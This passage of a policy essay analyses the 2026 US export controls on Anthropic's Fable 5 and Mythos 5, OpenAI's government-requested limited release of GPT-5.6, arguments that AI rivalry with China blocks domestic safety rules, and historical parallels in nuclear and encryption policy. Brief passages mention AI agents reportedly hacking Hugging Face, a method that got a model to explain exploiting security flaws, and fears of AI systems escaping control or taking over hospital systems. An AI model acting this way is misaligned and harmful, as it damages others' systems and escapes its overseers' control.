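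Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, both its own and competitors', could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of them, and every model that Anthropic tested could do that too. If this is right, the reported method gave a foreign intelligence service very little that it couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published an assessment of its own. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. But in the first few days, officials may reasonably have worried that a method that worked on small problems would work on larger ones.

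The Pentagon's feud with Anthropic makes the government's motives harder to judge. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to Fortune (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to place similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. That looks like punishment, but later events suggest that security mattered too. The government lifted the order once Anthropic had improved its safeguards, and it asked OpenAI, which had no such feud with the Pentagon, to hold back a similarly capable model.

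### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June, and talks continued for the rest of the month. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. These partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's own could also use the model. Fable 5 remained under the order, so Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, became available again first, though to far fewer people.

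The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those it classes as dangerous. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the method described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, including requests from Americans.

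At the same time, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, share information about serious failures of its safeguards, and set aside staff and compute for joint research. Much of this extended existing work. There is no public evidence that the Commerce Department made these promises a formal condition of lifting the order. But according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*, Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is an odd word for an export measure, because nobody needs the Commerce Department's approval to sell a product to Americans.

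### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a particular company to obtain a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its goods will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

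A risk from Chinese military intelligence would explain a licence requirement for users in China, but this requirement also covered foreign users elsewhere, such as an accountant in Canada. The government could reply that a spy can open an account from almost anywhere. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for its concern, but finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

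Four House members, two from each party, asked on 18 June whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence. Kessler testified a month later that there had been no interagency review and none was necessary, because BIS issues is-informed letters through a different procedure from the one for licences. His explanation may be enough for the power in the EAR, but it is less clearly enough for identifying an emerging technology, for which the act has its own process.

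A harder legal problem is what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. There are three candidates.

| What counts as the export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can handle them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as code for an attack | Foreign users who receive one | Lutnick's letter covered the models and did not single out any answers |
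| Use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS had advised that remote use of software was not an export |

Only a control on use could justify cutting off all foreign customers, and on this point the Commerce Department contradicted its past advice. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if the person receives no technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. Mayer Brown also takes the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS didn't already have power over remote use.

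Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the deemed-export rule to an ordinary user, a foreigner in the United States who types a request and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. To treat this exchange as an export, the department must show that it "releases" the technology to the user. But BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

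The government's best reply is that a user can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, which captures much of its ability without its weights. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this argument, since it has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation. The Harvard essay responds that the EAR don't treat ordinary software this way. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States isn't a deemed export. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make every conversation with a model a deemed export.

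Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, makes the government's case more broadly, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that an advanced AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern (in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*). This is a good argument that BIS can control the transfer of a model, but it doesn't show that a person who asks the model a question has received the model.

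The Commerce Department therefore had a reasonable case for controlling the weights and a much weaker one for controlling use. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote before the letter became public and thought it far from clear that remote use was an export. BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres abroad doesn't settle that question, because it applies the licence requirement to the chips.

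### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had built its legal software on Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claimed that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control act. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers might count as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. It asked the court to set the order aside and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

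The government lifted the order a week later, and no ruling has been publicly reported since. An injunction would now do little for Legion, so the court may dismiss the case as moot unless Legion can show that the government is likely to do the same thing again. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Whether use is an export could remain unresolved until the government issues another such letter and someone affected sues.

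### OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*.

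OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June, with about 20 partners. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

The government issued no public order and imposed no licence requirement, so OpenAI would not have broken any known law by refusing. After reports that the government had given the company a "green light", a White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were up to the companies. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing and barred mandatory licensing of new models.

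OpenAI nevertheless changed its rollout of GPT-5.6. It wrote that it was starting with a small group at the government's request and that this should not become the long-term default. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6*.

It is unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. It had just seen the government act against Anthropic, and according to Sacks, that order came after Anthropic had turned down a request. For this reason, HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) doubts that pre-release review is really voluntary. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

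Fear of an export order may not have been OpenAI's only reason. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut down its models. OpenAI may also have thought the goodwill was worth a short delay. The request changed OpenAI's behaviour without legally binding it, and the threat of export controls probably made the request harder to refuse.

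### Export control or domestic rule

The order to Anthropic suggests that export law, though aimed abroad, can regulate what an American developer releases at home. Anthropic had to comply or face criminal penalties, and it could find no way to comply except by withdrawing a product from its American customers. It was able to offer the product again after changing the safeguards for all users.

On a narrower view, the order affected Americans only by accident. If Anthropic had already verified every user's nationality, it could have cut off foreign users on 12 June and lawfully kept selling Fable 5 to Americans with the same weakness in its safeguards. A safety rule would probably not have allowed that, because an American criminal could exploit the weakness as easily as a foreign one. The order also did not limit how Anthropic trained its next model, except where its foreign staff needed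 Fable 5 or Mythos 5 for the work.

The order also set no standard for other developers. The House members asked which capability had caused concern, whether the department had tested other companies' models in the same way, and what Anthropic had to do to have the restrictions lifted. Without those answers, a developer can't prepare to meet a standard. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, said the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

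The narrower view describes the text of the order correctly but probably understates what officials wanted. If Sacks is right, they first asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, which would have affected Americans as much as foreigners. They may have sincerely feared foreign spies, but they lifted the order once the safeguards improved for all users, even though Anthropic still couldn't check nationality. They seem to have used export law because it was available and could take effect the same day.

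The GPT-5.6 case is in one way a clearer example of a domestic restriction, because the government's request applied regardless of nationality and kept the model from most Americans as well as most foreigners. But it was only a request, and it expired within two weeks.

Export law stopped an American release, but under conditions that may not last. A developer that expects another order can start verifying its users' nationality, as banks verify identity, and keep serving Americans next time. A court could also decide that using a model is not an export, which would let the government control the weights and the work of foreign staff but not ordinary customers' use. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS instead publish the technical characteristics that make a model a concern and apply them to every developer. Developers would then know which models were controlled, but they could still sell an unsafe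 model to Americans.

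## The argument that rivalry produces only rules aimed abroad

By late 2026 the US government had spent four years writing and rewriting binding rules on what China could buy. It had never finished its proposal to make American developers report large training runs, it had kept pre-release testing voluntary, and when it did stop an American model, in June 2026, it used export law. One explanation for this pattern is that rivalry with China decides which rules survive:

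1. A government in a technological race judges rules by their effect on its lead.
2. Rules aimed abroad, such as chip controls, widen the lead.
3. Domestic developer rules narrow it.
4. Therefore only rules aimed abroad become binding.

The conclusion follows only if the first premise means that the government cares about nothing but the lead. If it also cares about accidents at home, for example, it may accept a rule that narrows the lead.

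This argument is a prediction about what governments will do. Refuting the race argument, which is advice about what they should do, does not by itself refute the prediction, because governments can follow bad advice.

### Who has used the race argument

Company leaders used the race argument well before ChatGPT. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

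Officials and legislators soon made the same case. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Three months later Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing on "Winning the AI Race", argued that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) quotes both men as examples of the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win.

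*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applying the argument to military AI, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. On 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, President Trump rejected further federal regulation and said that restrictions would benefit China, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. Trump has also said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Townhall's *Scott Jennings Calls the AI Panic Will Give China the Advantage* (2026).

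A slightly different version of the argument is that regulation itself is Chinese. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes a company head who urged senators not to adopt China's state-driven model. He was worried that this kind of regulation would harm the public, rather than about the size of the US lead.

Several AI companies argued both against domestic limits and for rules aimed abroad. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House that state AI laws could undermine national security, and in the same submission it proposed keeping much of the Diffusion Rule's structure. According to Abiri, Amodei told Congress in July 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he called chip controls "existentially important". Chhabra (2025) testified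 to the Senate for Anthropic that December that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

The argument is strongest when its proponent accepts that AI is dangerous. This version assumes that the first country to build AI far more capable than people gains a decisive military and economic advantage, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed in a passage quoted in *Against racing to AGI*. It also assumes that China will race whatever the United States does, which *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes as a common claim among advocates of racing. On these assumptions, an American safety rule delays only American developers. If a less careful Chinese developer finishes first as a result, the rule may have protected nobody. Chip controls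 delay the Chinese developer instead, which gives American developers more time to be careful. A cautious government could therefore prefer rules aimed abroad on safety grounds.

US policy has broadly followed this reasoning. Abiri notes that the US government rejected a global pause and strict international caps on advanced models because it expected authoritarian rivals to ignore them, and instead backed chip controls and voluntary agreements with allies.

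### An illustrative example

Suppose, for illustration, that American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, that an export rule would lengthen the lead by three months, and that a safety rule for American developers would shorten it by two.

| Rules adopted | Lead |
|---|---|
| Neither | 6 months |
| Export rule only | 9 months |
| Safety rule only | 4 months |
| Both | 7 months |

According to the argument, a government that cares only about its lead will adopt the export rule and reject the safety rule, because it would rather lead by nine months than by seven.

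Suppose the government also takes accidents at home into account. It would give up three months of lead to avoid the accidents that the safety rule prevents, and the rule shortens the lead by only two months, so the government adopts both rules. Together they still leave a lead of seven months, one more than the government started with.

Another government might want to keep its present six-month lead but see little value in a longer one. It would reject the safety rule on its own, because that would cut the lead to four months, but could accept it together with the export rule, which would make up the loss.

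All three governments would choose the export rule over the safety rule if they could have only one, but only the first rejects the safety rule altogether. Rivalry affects which rule a government prefers, but doesn't by itself exclude either. Amodei's position shows that someone can care a great deal about the lead and want both. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he endorsed binding tests before release and a government power to block unsafe models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*. He also called for export controls in that essay, according to saanyaojha in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*.

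Low priority can keep a rule from passing for years, because Congress has limited time. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported a bipartisan push after the midterm elections to put stricter chip controls into the year-end defence bill, while the shape of any domestic AI legislation was still unclear. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found support in both parties for safety rules on frontier developers, but described the scope and timing of any new laws as uncertain.

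Real governments don't have such precise numbers. Epoch AI's estimates of the American lead ranged from four to 14 months, so a loss of two months would be hard to detect. Chip controls may also add less to the lead than officials hope if Chinese developers adapt. If the export rule in the example added only one month, the package would leave a lead of five months.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

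A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, the "enmity" between teams, measures how much a team has at stake in winning. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that *n* teams all choose safety level *s*, and one considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε.

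- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and now runs an extra risk ε of disaster when it does, so it loses ε/*n*.

At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases safety, because differences in capability then matter more and cutting corners is less likely to change who wins.

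The paper also solves the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

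Knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close takes risks to stay ahead. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But when enmity and μ are both low, the race can be safer if every team knows all the capabilities than if each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and μ is high, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

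In the model, every precaution slows a team down, which supports the third premise. But a race does not by itself make competitors give up safety, because the teams care about avoiding disasters as well as winning. Even two bitter rivals take full precautions when μ = 2 and neither knows its own capability.

The same formulas show what two rivals could gain from an agreement. With μ = 1, *e* = 1 and no information, each team chooses *s* = 0.5. Each wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, so its chance of success is 25%. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time but would always succeed when it won, raising its chance to 50%. If only one did so, its chance would fall to 12.5%, so each team would benefit from a rule that bound both but lose by adopting the rule alone.

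Export controls aren't part of the model, but a control that holds back the second team would widen the capability gap between the top two, Δ. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the second team can overtake an overly cautious leader by cutting its own precautions. The highest level of safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to do this is Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0.5 and a control widens Δ from 0.3 to 0.4, the leader's safety rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 40% to 20%. But if the control also raises enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises to 50%. A longer lead can therefore allow more caution, provided that the way a country gets it doesn't make the rivalry much worse.

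The model leaves out much of what matters for regulation. It has no government that could require a team to take precautions. There is one race with one winner, and a disaster can happen only after a team has won. Teams can't copy each other, and all feel the same enmity. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge some of these simplifications and suggest refinements, such as uncertain information and different levels of enmity. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader proposed adding a government regulator. Another argued that developers may need some kinds of safety to make their AI effective in the real world, in which case precautions would slow teams less than the model assumes.

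### Whether chip controls help and safety rules hurt

Graylin and Rosenwasser reject the second and third premises. Like other critics of the chip controls, they argue that scarcity pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper, open models. In late 2024, open Chinese models accounted for less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. In 2026, they accounted for about 61% of usage among the top models there.

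Abiri cites a more direct measure of quality, the Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity.

Neither figure shows what would have happened without the controls, and OpenRouter's users may pick a model because it is cheap. But a lead in models seems hard to keep. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI companies publish research, hire one another's staff and train models on one another's outputs. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own four months later.

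Arbel and Tokson contrast this with advanced lithography, where leads have lasted for decades because they depend on factories, capital and manufacturing skill. If they are right, the second premise is more plausible for chipmaking machines than for models, because a control on machines protects an advantage that a rival can't copy from a paper.

US officials have treated rivalry with China as a reason both to tighten chip export controls and to loosen them. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to keep China behind. According to Transformer, David Sacks argued that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, and he preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips.

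Graylin and Rosenwasser dispute the third premise by pointing to China's own rules. A company must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before it offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public, and more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. The industry still grew quickly. China therefore binds its own developers while taking part in the same rivalry, which is a problem for the strict version of the argument.

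The Chinese review is a weaker example of safety regulation. Much of it concerns political content, and an industry can grow quickly despite a rule that slows it down. Rivalry may also have softened the rules. Abiri writes that Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 draft, and cites scholars who link the lenient approach to competition. Beijing seems to weigh leading in AI against political control, and to give up some of each for the other.

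Graylin and Rosenwasser concede that heavy-handed rules can slow a field and entrench large companies. The third premise is probably true of some domestic rules and false of others, but the prediction depends on what officials believe about them. A government may reject a useful safety rule that would cause little delay because it wrongly expects a delay of months.

### Whether there is a race at all

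Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, has challenged the idea behind the first premise. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that the story of a US–China race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He says the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West, and that many of the people telling it gain investment, influence or lighter regulation from it. He argues that the real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is between companies based mainly in the United States.

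Transformer supports this with evidence about China from research its reporter did with Ó hÉigeartaigh. The government's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on using AI across the economy and doesn't mention AGI. Beijing also has not moved to gather the country's compute into one project. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, had raised about $2 billion from private funding rounds and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

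The article also reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

This is good evidence that American officials have exaggerated how much China's government is aiming at AGI, but it doesn't rule out a serious rivalry. Abiri reports that President Xi Jinping called AI a "strategic technology" in April 2025 and told officials to master advanced chips and basic software. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they are pursuing AGI. Graylin and Rosenwasser take Beijing's resistance to the H200 as a sign that it isn't rushing, but a government preparing for a long contest might also accept weaker chips now to build up its own industry.

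A company's stake in the story doesn't make it false. If it is false today, American policy could still make it true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold.

The prediction requires only that American officials believe they are in a race, so it could hold even if most of Ó hÉigeartaigh's critique is right. But the critique suggests another reason for the lack of domestic rules. AI developers have commercial reasons to oppose regulation, and they can persuade politicians by citing competition with China. If lobbying explains much of the pattern, a change in public opinion could alter it even if the rivalry stayed the same. Lobbying can't be the whole explanation, because Nvidia lobbied for permission to sell its best chips to China and didn't get it.

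### Four conditions for a domestic rule

A government that cares about both its lead and harm at home can weigh a domestic rule as follows:

(*P* + *R* − *D*) × *V* + *H*

*P* is the number of months of lead that the rule protects, *R* is the delay to the rival if it adopts a matching rule, and *D* is the delay to the country's own developers. *V* is the value the government puts on each month of lead, and *H* is the value of the harm the rule prevents at home. The government should accept the rule if the total is positive. The total can be positive because the rule protects the lead, because the rival matches it, because the delay to the country's own developers is small, or because the harm it prevents at home is large.

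A government that counts only the lead ignores *H*, but it would still accept a rule that protected more of the lead than it gave up. So even under the strict version of the first premise, the conclusion follows only if every domestic rule narrows the lead. Earlier rivalries, in which governments sometimes bound their own industries, offer a test of these conditions.

Security rules are the clearest example of rules that protect the lead. A rival that steals a model's weights gets the result of the training without paying for it. Arbel and Tokson think American AI companies' defences are often inadequate against skilled state hackers. They also cite Anthropic's report that Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use for training. Suppose a security rule delays American developers by one month but prevents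 a theft that had a 50% chance of shortening their lead by four months. The rule saves two months of lead on average and loses one, so even a government that cares only about the lead should adopt it. Such a rule could bind developers quite tightly, but it would do little to make a model safe for its American users.

If the United States and China adopt matching rules, both are delayed and the lead stays roughly where it was. MeriTalk reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has called for a pause on the most advanced AI development together with an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China". Each side needs a way to check the other, since a country that secretly kept training would gain from the other's restraint. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build the means to monitor and halt dangerous AI work. They note that leading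 training runs are fairly visible because they currently need many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

China's existing filing system would not meet this condition, because it gives American officials no way to check what a Chinese lab is training. There is also little sign of agreement on limits. According to Abiri, Beijing opposes any framework that might contain its progress, and the only binding commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety was to meet again.

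The delay depends heavily on what a rule covers. BIS's abandoned reporting proposal would have taken developers little time and would hardly have affected the lead. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 lasted less than two weeks, and the company could presumably keep using the model for its own research. A limit on training would reduce the lead more because it would hold up the research itself.

Casar argues that even a pause would reduce the American lead less than it seems, because Chinese developers train on American models and would slow down too. If they lost half a month for every month of American delay, the two-month safety rule in the earlier example would shorten the lead by only one month. Nobody has measured this effect, and it would weaken as Chinese developers relied more on their own research.

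Some dangers at home don't depend on who is ahead. Barnett and Scher worry most about AI systems that people can't control, and a country gains nothing from a lead if its own system escapes control. According to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, Senator Mark Warner considers talk of human extinction "over the top" but still wants safety standards because groups of AI agents might take over a bank's or a hospital's systems. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several bills that members of Congress proposed after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face that July.

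An accident could also make a country lose its lead. In the six-month example, suppose that without the safety rule there is a 25% chance of an accident so bad that Congress halts American training for a year. The expected delay from an accident is three months, which is longer than the two-month delay from the rule. A government that cared only about staying ahead would then have a reason to adopt the rule.

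People who make the race argument can reply that an American rule won't stop a Chinese developer from causing the same disaster. This reply is strong when the disaster would spread worldwide, because a rule in one country removes only part of the risk. It is much weaker when an American company's AI agent shuts down an American hospital, because a domestic rule can prevent that whatever China does.

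## Rivalries in which governments bound their own industries

The United States, the Soviet Union and China have all restricted their own nuclear or computing work during a rivalry. The cases closest to AI are American atomic energy law, American encryption controls, the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, and China's rules for its own AI companies. They differ in whom they bound, how long they lasted, how far rivalry motivated them, and whether they made anyone safer or only protected secrets.

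### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Almost a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which barred American companies from owning plutonium or enriched uranium. A new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, became the owner of all such material in the country, including any made later. The Commission also became the only lawful owner of plants that could make enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could run those plants as contractors, but they had to accept frequent inspections and follow the Commission's safety and security rules.

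Hospitals and laboratories could borrow small amounts from the Commission, though never enough for a weapon. A company that wanted to use atomic energy commercially needed a licence. The Commission couldn't issue one until the president had sent Congress a report on that kind of use and 90 days had passed.

The act also created a category of "restricted data", which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using it to generate power. The only exception was information that the Commission had decided was safe to publish, so the category included even what a physicist worked out without government help. Anyone who disclosed such data to injure the United States could face the death penalty, and anyone who disclosed it while having reason to believe that it would help a foreign country faced up to ten years in prison.

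The secrecy rules were therefore aimed at other countries, even though they applied to Americans. The ownership rules went further, because a company couldn't make plutonium even for an American customer who would never export it.

Rivalry with the Soviet Union explains the secrecy better than it explains government ownership. The United States was the only country with the bomb until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but Congress toughened the atomic energy bill's secrecy provisions after the public learned in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Congress had other reasons to favor government ownership. Taxpayers had already paid for nearly all the plants, and few legislators wanted private companies to have the means to make a bomb.

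Under the act's safety provisions, the Commission had to refuse material to anyone who couldn't meet its standards for protecting health and preventing explosions, and take back material from anyone who broke them. But the Commission also made the country's bombs and promoted atomic energy, so it was largely regulating itself. Congress didn't give safety regulation to a separate agency until 1974.

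None of this slowed the American weapons programme. The act required the president to decide at least once a year how much bomb material the Commission should produce, and the stockpile grew from about nine bombs in 1946 to about 300 in 1950. The burden fell on companies interested in nuclear power and on allies. The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes a substantial rift with Britain, which could no longer get information from the wartime bomb project even though it had contributed technology and staff. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

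The 1946 act was mainly a way to control bombs and secrets, but Congress began to loosen it within a few years. *Public Law 235* (1951) let the Commission share some restricted data with other countries, subject to conditions. Congress then replaced the 1946 act with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which let companies own reactors if they had a licence. From 1964, companies could own the fuel too. But the 1954 act made no substantial change to the section on making and holding weapons, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The 1954 act became the basis for regulating the safety of private power stations. It is still in force, and Congress last amended it in July 2024.

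### Encryption controls in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the US government classed encryption software as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to export it. Americans could use and sell encryption of any strength within the country without permission.

The strength of encryption depends largely on the length of the key. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. From 1992 the government readily approved exports of ordinary commercial software with 40-bit keys, but usually refused longer ones. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a 40-bit key in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 workstations. Two years later Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke one in three and a half hours. Neither could have broken a 128-bit key this way, because it has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible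 values.

Netscape made a version of its web browser with 128-bit encryption for Americans and one with weaker, 40-bit encryption for everyone else. Many Americans used the weaker version because they could download it without proving where they lived. Other companies didn't want to pay to maintain two products, so they sold the weaker one everywhere. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded in 1996 that the export controls had made strong encryption harder to get inside the United States.

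This resembles what happened to Anthropic in June 2026, when Americans lost access to a product because of a rule about foreigners, since the company couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. Unlike Anthropic, Netscape could give foreigners a weaker version.

The controls were meant to keep foreign communications readable, but they also made ordinary users less safe, since criminals could break a 40-bit key as easily as an intelligence agency could. They dated from the Cold War, but by the 1990s officials worried more about terrorists, criminals and hostile governments in general than about losing a technological race. The controls are therefore weak evidence about what rivalry leads to, though they do provide good evidence that export rules can change products at home.

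A proposal for an openly domestic rule was less successful. In 1997 FBI director Louis Freeh asked Congress to ensure that police could read encrypted messages inside the United States. A House committee approved a bill that would have required products sold to Americans to allow this, but Congress never passed it.

In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the export controls in court. As a graduate student he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department had told him he needed a licence to publish it. He argued that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech protected by the First Amendment. A federal judge agreed, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld her decision two to one. The court withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the government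 relaxed its rules before they did.

*Bernstein* therefore left no binding appeals ruling, though another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. This reasoning would be hard to extend to a model's weights, because the Ninth Circuit panel relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and nobody can read a list of billions of numbers that way.

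In January 2000 the US government allowed companies to export ordinary commercial encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. By then foreign companies were selling strong encryption, and American online shops needed it too. But in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys of the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

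### The 1963 test ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground if no radioactive debris leaves the country. The treaty mainly bound the three governments' own weapons programmes, but it also limited civilian projects, including an American plan to blast a new canal through Central America with nuclear explosives.

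The treaty served both safety and the rivals' military interests. Atmospheric tests had spread radioactive strontium around the world, and scientists were finding it in milk and children's teeth. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both sides. Stopping alone would have made neither side much safer, because the other's tests would still have produced fallout.

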